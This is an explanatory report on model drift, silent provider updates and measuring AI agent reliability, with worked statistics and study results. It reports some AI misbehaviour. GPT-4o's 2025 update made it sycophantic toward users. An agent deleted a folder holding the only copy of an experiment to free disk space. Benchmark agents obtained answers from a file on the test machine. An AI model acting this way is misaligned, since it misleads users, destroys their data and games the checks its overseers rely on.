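A large shift may do little harm, depending on how people use the model's output. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the PSI of the patient's presenting complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of 24 quarters. Over those years the model's average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than its 0.860 at training. For someone who only needs to rank patients by their chance of admission, nearly every alarm would have been false. But the hospital would have used the model to forecast beds, and the model's average error rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day.

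Drift alarms are therefore better used to prompt an investigation than to trigger retraining. They are still useful, since *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

### Estimating accuracy when answers come late

Comparing predictions with outcomes is a direct check for degradation, but the outcomes can take a long time to arrive. They took between a day and eight weeks in Kopanitsa's four systems, and may take a year for a loan. Small numbers of customers add to the delay. If a lender approves 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, nine defaults instead of five could easily be bad luck. Bad luck would not easily explain 600 defaults instead of 500 among 10,000 such customers.

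Some methods estimate accuracy without waiting for the answers to new cases. Importance weighting uses old cases with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Suppose the lender in the first table predicts repayment for anyone with a risk below 50%. It is right about 95% of applicants without a missed payment and 70% of those with one, or 90% overall. After each shift, the method reweights the first two figures to match the new mix of applicants.

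| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 85% | 85% |
| Label shift | 89% | 80% |
| Concept drift | 90% | 86% |

The estimate is exact for covariate shift and too optimistic for other kinds of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(y|x) has not changed, but a worried lender wants to know whether it has. Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence or from how often several models agree. For gradual shifts, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) offers a practical compromise in which the team obtains correct answers only for the cases that contribute most to the estimate's uncertainty.

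### Which responses work

Recalibration, the smallest repair, adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit recent outcomes, usually without changing how the model ranks people. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises that recalibration is often enough when a model still ranks people well but overstates or understates their risk. It would not have helped the veterans' model much, because flagging the top 10% depends only on the ranking.

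Retraining can improve the ranking too. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four policies on 1.35 million loans, testing each one every year from 2010 to 2018.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 |
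| Update when triggered (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 0.032 |

More than half of the triggered policy's gain in AUROC came from a single retraining. Two features of the study make the updates look better, though. The original model was trained only on loans from June 2007 to 2009, so retraining gave it more data as well as newer data. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the triggers after seeing how drift and performance developed over the whole period, which a real lender cannot do.

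Other studies suggest that a few well-timed updates can match frequent ones. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney injury model that was better calibrated with one retraining and two recalibrations over six years than with yearly retraining. In the admissions study by Williams and colleagues, retraining cut the error from 7.4 beds a day to about four, and retraining every six months worked as well as every three. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a triggered policy beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even when answers arrived late.

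Retraining does not always restore lost performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The best retrained version started and ended higher but also declined, from 0.30 to 0.22.

Refitting a model can also make it worse, most simply when there is too little new data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* refitted a score on 250 new survey responses, which typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. In all four survey years, the refitted score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the old score's. Recalibration needs less data because it estimates only one or two numbers. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that no updating method was best across earlier studies, and that the choice depended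 on the amount of new data and how common the outcome was.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore proposes that a team retrain only if it has enough reliable answers, and otherwise alert a person. The team first tries the new model for a limited period and goes back to the previous version if the new one does worse. Going back undoes a bad update but doesn't fix errors caused by a change in the world, because the previous version is even older.

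Updating an assistant that reads documents takes much less work than retraining a model. The airline can publish a new refund page the day the rule changes, but it also has to remove the old one. *When Benchmarks Age* found that outdated passages often led models to give old answers even when they seemed to know the new ones. If both versions stay in the document store, the answer depends on what the search returns.

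The last option is to switch the model off. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it did not work well enough after the patients changed. Nobody can retrain a model on a new disease in its first weeks, when hardly any outcomes are known, so a hospital that relies on such an alert needs staff who can spot sepsis without it.

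## Changes made to the model behind the same name

A hosted language model can also get worse because its provider changes it, even if the world stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

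| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers told apart | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removing any text around the code | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions answered correctly by an agent searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

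Several of the largest changes were in the format of the output. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and these stopped the programs from running. With the marks removed, its code was better than the earlier version's. The agent's low score in March had a similar cause. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the agent's software could not read.

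The result for prime numbers was the most disputed. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on primes, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers to the test. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both were mostly guessing. The critique concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of ability.

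Chen and colleagues then added their own composites, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. About two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5, whereas the critique had left out numbers with small factors. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84% on the revised test, so the new results do not settle the matter. The March version may have been doing little more than checking the last digit.

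The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less to a firm whose software runs the model's code automatically, because its product stops working in either case, as the critique also points out.

Some of the differences between versions are ordinary run-to-run inconsistency. To measure it, Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than repetition alone would explain. (OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so the study shows how much an update can change rather than catching a silent one.)

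### What a provider can change

A provider controls everything between the user's message and the answer. It can retrain the weights, store them at lower numerical precision to save money, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three occasions in 2025 when the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. At the time, two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

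Safety filters can change which model answers a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers send high-risk requests for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. A post quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised users a notice when this happens. Without one, a programmer whose harmless request triggered the filter would see a worse answer with no explanation.

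Some API names are also designed to switch to newer versions of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

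The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. User approval is a poor check on sycophancy because people often like being agreed with.

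After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that served its Claude models in August and September 2025.

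The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers then made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The rate of misrouting also depended on where a customer bought access, and on Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

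The second fault, a configuration error, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

The third bug surfaced after an attempted repair. To choose a token, the software first looks for the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. With certain batch sizes, the method could return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

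Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because the results were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had complained since early August, but the symptoms differed between platforms and the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

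### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
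| System prompt set word limits on replies | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding-quality evaluation |

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but firms that called the models through the API saw no difference. A message in the product explained the first change to users. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss from that change.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code review because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing external builds. The word limits passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a wider set of tests.

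User reports prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, but such reports are hard to interpret. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), which covers OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, reports a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behaviour rather than a single large fault. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison) notes that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded.

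### Watching the probabilities

A customer can look for changes without waiting for complaints. Chauvin and colleagues send the same one-letter prompt, "x", again and again and ask for a single token in reply. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with it. These fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the method averages each token's log probability over many requests and compares two periods:

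S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last week and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.6 this week, S is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3, or 0.3. To see whether 0.3 is unusual, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and recalculates S each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

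Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five small open models, each with 58 altered versions, some barely different from the original. The costs are for hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

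The margins of error of the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage is the lower cost. In one experiment, log probabilities also revealed much smaller changes. They reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions detected a change reliably only when one in 16 was removed, and the text comparison only when half were.

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints, each a model served by one provider, every hour for over four months. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on openly available models. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

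The method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it did any harm. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach return log probabilities. Hourly sampling is also likely to miss intermittent faults. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would affect about one hourly sample every five days.

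### Testing for a change in disposition

Tests on the text of answers cost more, but they measure what customers receive. Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, tests for changes in what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being stopped. For two of the three tendencies he tested, he wrote 30 questions in six wordings each. An AI judge classifies the model's answers from before and after a change. If the judge has the same biases both times, they largely cancel out.

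Kaplan first compared two samples from the same model to check that the difference was about zero. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, raising the share of harmful advice step by step, to see how sensitive the test was. It reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. When it detects no shift, it gives the size of the change it could have missed.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Its answers looked normal with reasoning on, even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An airline should therefore test its assistant at every reasoning setting it might use, especially since a provider may change the default, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The models in this experiment were small and were deliberately retrained, so the results do not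 show how often providers' updates cause such shifts.

### What pinning covers

The usual defence is to pin a version, which means requesting the model by a dated or numbered name instead of a name that switches to the newest release. This should keep the weights fixed. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a GPT-4o version from August 2024 that they tracked from June to December 2025.

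Pinning a model version does not stop the serving software from changing, so it would not have protected a customer from Anthropic's three faults in 2025. To hold everything constant, a firm has to run an open model on its own computers. The suspected changes to hosted open models suggest that renting one is not enough.

### A fixed set of tests

A firm can also keep a regression set, a fixed collection of test questions that it runs whenever the model might have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping the questions by risk and setting a pass mark for each group. A coding assistant might have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and commit no security violations. Separate pass marks prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another. If the new version misses any pass mark, the firm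 does not adopt it until someone has reviewed the failure.

Tests can block an update only if the firm is free to refuse it. A silent update is already live when the tests run, so if one fails, the firm can only change its instructions to the model or switch to another model.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Database and login code was stable, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that an unannounced change to the model caused this, but with so few runs it could easily be run-to-run inconsistency. They list how to set pass marks despite such variation as an open problem.

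### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose an airline has 200 test questions with known answers. While its assistant is working well, the airline runs the set twice and saves both runs. It has to do this in advance because it may lose access to the old model after a silent update. Some weeks later, customers complain and the airline runs the set again.

| Runs compared | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Results changed |
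|---|---|---|---|
| First saved run and second saved run | 5 | 4 | 9 (4.5%) |
| First saved run and new run | 20 | 6 | 26 (13%) |

The first row measures the noise. If the model had not changed since, each changed result in the second row would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 26 tosses, a split of 20 to 6 or more uneven happens about 1% of the time. The assistant has probably got worse, and the best estimate of the loss is 14 questions in 200, or 7 percentage points.

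An airline that ran this test daily and acted on every result at the 1% level would still have three or four false alarms a year. Before acting, it should run all 200 questions again and compare the results with the second saved run. Repeating only the 20 questions that newly failed would be misleading, because some failed by chance and will pass next time even if the model is worse.

A reassuring result can also be misleading. If the new run had differed from the first by 5 losses and 4 gains, the true loss could still be about three percentage points.

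The airline should then examine the failures. If 15 of the 20 are replies that its booking software could not read, it has the same problem as people who used code written by GPT-4 in 2023, and it may need only a small change to its software.

### Releasing an update in stages

When the airline can choose the date of an update, it can give the new version a small share of conversations first. It should compare results such as correct refunds as well as customers' ratings, since ratings favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. A small trial reveals only common or severe problems. A fault that affects 0.8% of conversations would appear about four times in a trial of 500. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, but its three faults still got through. After the 2026 problems, it promised longer trial periods, more tests and gradual releases for any change that might make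 Claude less capable.

If the new version does worse, the airline can roll back to the old one. It should save the old prompt and settings as well as the model's name, because instructions that work with one version may fail with another.

### When the old version disappears

Users can pin a model version or roll back to it only until the provider retires it. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. In a more recent forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, users were confused when GPT-5.3-Codex disappeared from their list of models. One of them could still use it through another company's coding tool.

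A pin therefore postpones changes, and the customer receives them all at once when it has to move to a newer version. If the airline waits until the last day, it can't compare the two versions side by side or go back if the new one fails. The airline should test the replacement as soon as it is available, while the old version still works, and leave enough time to rewrite its instructions.

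## Setting a reliability requirement and testing against it

Before an airline moves its assistant to a new model version, it has to decide what the new version must achieve. A usable requirement specifies a kind of failure, the highest acceptable rate, and the conditions in which that rate has to hold. "At least 95% accurate" is a weak requirement because it doesn't limit how much the answers may vary between runs or how much damage the wrong answers may do.

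### Twelve measures from Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed reliability practices in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better).

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Identical runs | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
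| Robustness | Changed conditions | Accuracy with tool faults, with reformatted data and with reworded requests, each divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether confidence shows which tasks will fail | 1 − ECE; AUROC; 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Harm from failures | Share of tasks with no broken rule; 1 − average severity where a rule was broken |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and 1 minus the Brier score. Safety has its own score:

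safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those tasks)

A task's severity is the severity of its worst violation, rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An assistant that did something disastrous in one task out of 100 and behaved perfectly in the rest would score 0.99 for safety. Averaging that score with the other scores would hide the disaster, so Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard limit.

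Outcome consistency is the measure closest to what a customer notices:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. If the assistant grants a valid refund on four attempts out of five, p_t is 0.8 and the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. Five successes or five failures would score 1, so one run that differs from the other four lowers the score by almost two-thirds.

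The formula gives different scores to two assistants that are both 80% accurate. One that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36 over a very large number of runs. With five runs per task, the second would average 0.49, because it would succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck. Even an agent that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2 over five runs, rather than 0.

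According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Scores from before that correction are too low.

### How the study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, because the other 24 had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions.

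Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they renamed data fields, changed date formats, or made tools fail with errors such as timeouts. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as opening an account without checking the caller's identity.

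The fault test may have been less severe than its 20% chance of a fault per tool call suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table shows four of the 15 agents on the dashboard.

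| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration (1 − ECE) | AUROC | Reworded requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

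The most accurate agent could barely distinguish its successes from its failures. The least accurate agent was fairly consistent, mainly because it failed the same tasks every time, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench most models' confidence was little help in deciding which tasks to hand to a person. Tool faults and reformatted data did little harm to most models, but models still varied widely in their sensitivity to rewording. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

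The description "only a little" depends partly on the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already at least 0.84 for every agent, so that third had little room to rise. The six agents with the highest overall scores are also the six most accurate, partly because predictability is measured with the Brier score, which depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.83 on predictability if it were right 80% of the time and 0.43 if it were right 30% of the time.

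The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. Two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and each ran with a single agent program. An AI judge assessed safety. A temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents that need some randomness to perform best. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

Faulty tests also distort some measures more than others. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Predictability improved for almost every agent after the 24 flawed tasks were removed. The researchers also found that agents on GAIA could get the answers from a file on the test machine or from copies online, and they blocked that access before the final runs.

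In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The 20-run business benchmark described earlier is better evidence about the models an airline would choose between now, though it covers only consistency.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work because current agents are far from perfectly accurate, and new benchmarks keep getting harder as models improve. They are responding to the objection that such work is a distraction and developers should simply make models more capable, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. They accept that argument only for perfectly accurate models.

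Under the consistency formula, a system with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% accuracy, it must be at least 0.96. Accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when there are almost no errors. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which have similar accuracy but very different consistency, are well short of that level.

A second objection is that some users want variety. Someone who asks for ten slogans doesn't want the same ten every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose.

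### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting N steps right is p^N. At 99% per step and 100 steps, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* turns the formula around to find the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln s / ln p

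| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) takes an optimistic view of this because a seemingly small gain in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent jobs in simulated business software. The models passed 93% of single jobs. For chains of 20, the formula predicted a pass rate of 41%, but the models achieved 74%, or 61% when chains that no model ever passed are included. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier jobs it depends on. The rest probably comes from correlated errors, since a model that handles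 the early jobs in one piece of software tends to handle the later ones too.

*Beyond pass@1* reports a case in the other direction. A Qwen model solved 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. But in the same paper, GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the job in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest ones, which fits that explanation less well and suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start.

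Correlation between errors can make an error-free run much more likely at the same average error rate. Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps are wrong on average, but the errors come in streaks of about ten, and a new streak starts at only one step in 1,000. The chance of 100 steps without an error is then 0.999^100, or 90%, compared with 37% for independent errors. The runs that do go wrong contain many errors instead of one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) similarly describes agents' results as either fine or badly derailed, and treats the formula for independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed.

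Rahman, Kim and colleagues looked for such streaks in 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). In the two fields with a label for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that some of this clustering may occur because hard tasks produce more errors throughout.

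An agent's ability to recover from mistakes also affects the reliability calculation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent that makes a mistake at 3% of steps while it is on track. Until the agent corrects the mistake, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into a final failure. The model's third parameter is the chance per step that the agent notices and corrects the mistake.

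| Chance per step of correcting a mistake | Runs that avoid final failure for 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 45% | 76% |

The agent makes mistakes equally often in all three rows. An airline may therefore gain more from helping its assistant notice errors than from using a slightly more accurate model. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recovered without recognising their mistakes, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents operating computers more often noticed an error but did not recover. A booking system that returns "refund refused: fare not refundable" gives the assistant more information for correcting its mistake than one that returns "error".

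### How many trials show that a failure is rare?

Suppose the airline runs 300 test conversations and sees no wrong refunds. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^300. Setting this chance to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, this 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

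Any failure in the test raises the number of trials needed:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

An assistant that barely meets the requirement will usually fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The airline needs either an assistant several times better than the requirement or a much longer test that allows some failures.

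These figures assume independent trials. If the airline gets its 300 conversations by running 30 requests ten times each, and the assistant tends to pass or fail a given request every time, the airline has evidence on only 30 requests, not 300. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Similarly, a perfect score on the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks could not rule out failure on 11% of such tasks.

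Wan and colleagues allowed for this by calculating the margin of error from the simulated worlds, because each model's 55 attempts at the longest chains came from only 11 of them. GPT-5.5's score of 72.7% then has an interval from 45.5% to 90.9%, roughly twice as wide as it would be if the attempts were independent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for explicit statistical models of benchmark results.

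The trials also have to resemble real use. If one customer request in ten is unusual and the test contains only routine ones, the overall failure rate could still be almost 11% after 300 trials without a failure, because the system could fail on 1% of routine requests and all of the unusual ones. The airline should sample test requests from real conversations and set a separate limit for rare kinds. It also has to test again when the model changes, using a regression set, and when customers or rules change, using the drift checks described earlier.

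Some reliability targets are too strict to verify with this kind of test. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by observation would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers instead rely on deterministic software and on analysing each way a part can fail, neither of which is available for a language model.

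### Severity sets the limit

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the airline will accept an average loss of 10 cents per conversation from each kind of failure. Dividing 10 cents by the cost of one failure gives the highest acceptable rate, and the 3/n rule then gives how large the test must be.

| Failure | Cost | Highest rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
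| Wrong answer about a refund | $45 | 0.22% | 1,350 |
| Wrong booking cancelled | $1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Another customer's data revealed | $50,000 | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

The airline can run the first test in a day and the second with some effort, but it can't realistically run the third. For that failure it needs a barrier outside the model, such as a booking system that returns only the logged-in customer's records, so that the assistant never receives another customer's data and can't reveal it.

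A test for severe failures has to check an agent's actions as well as the result. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted the largest folder it could find, and finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, although the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

The average loss also treats many small failures and one large one as equally bad if they have the same total loss. A small airline might survive a thousand wrong answers more easily than one serious leak, so it would set the third limit even lower. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore recommends that test reports include the worst outcomes and how widely severity varies, along with the averages.

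### What human review adds

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts on its own. They give the example of coding assistants, which were far from reliable but became popular because programmers check the code.

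The benefit of review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the assistant is wrong in 5% of refund decisions and staff catch 80% of the errors, 1% of decisions will still be wrong. To meet the 0.22% limit in the table, staff would have to catch about 96% of the errors.

The Princeton study does not measure how many errors reviewers catch, and other evidence gives reason for caution about relying on them to catch confident errors. People can find such errors when that is their whole job. Two annotators working separately on the runs collected by Rahman and colleagues agreed well on where the first mistake was (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the two students who checked HalluHard's claims took about five minutes per claim, so checking an answer with ten claims would take about 50 minutes. In ordinary work people often skip the check, as the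 lawyers who filed invented citations did, even though they had strong reasons to do it.

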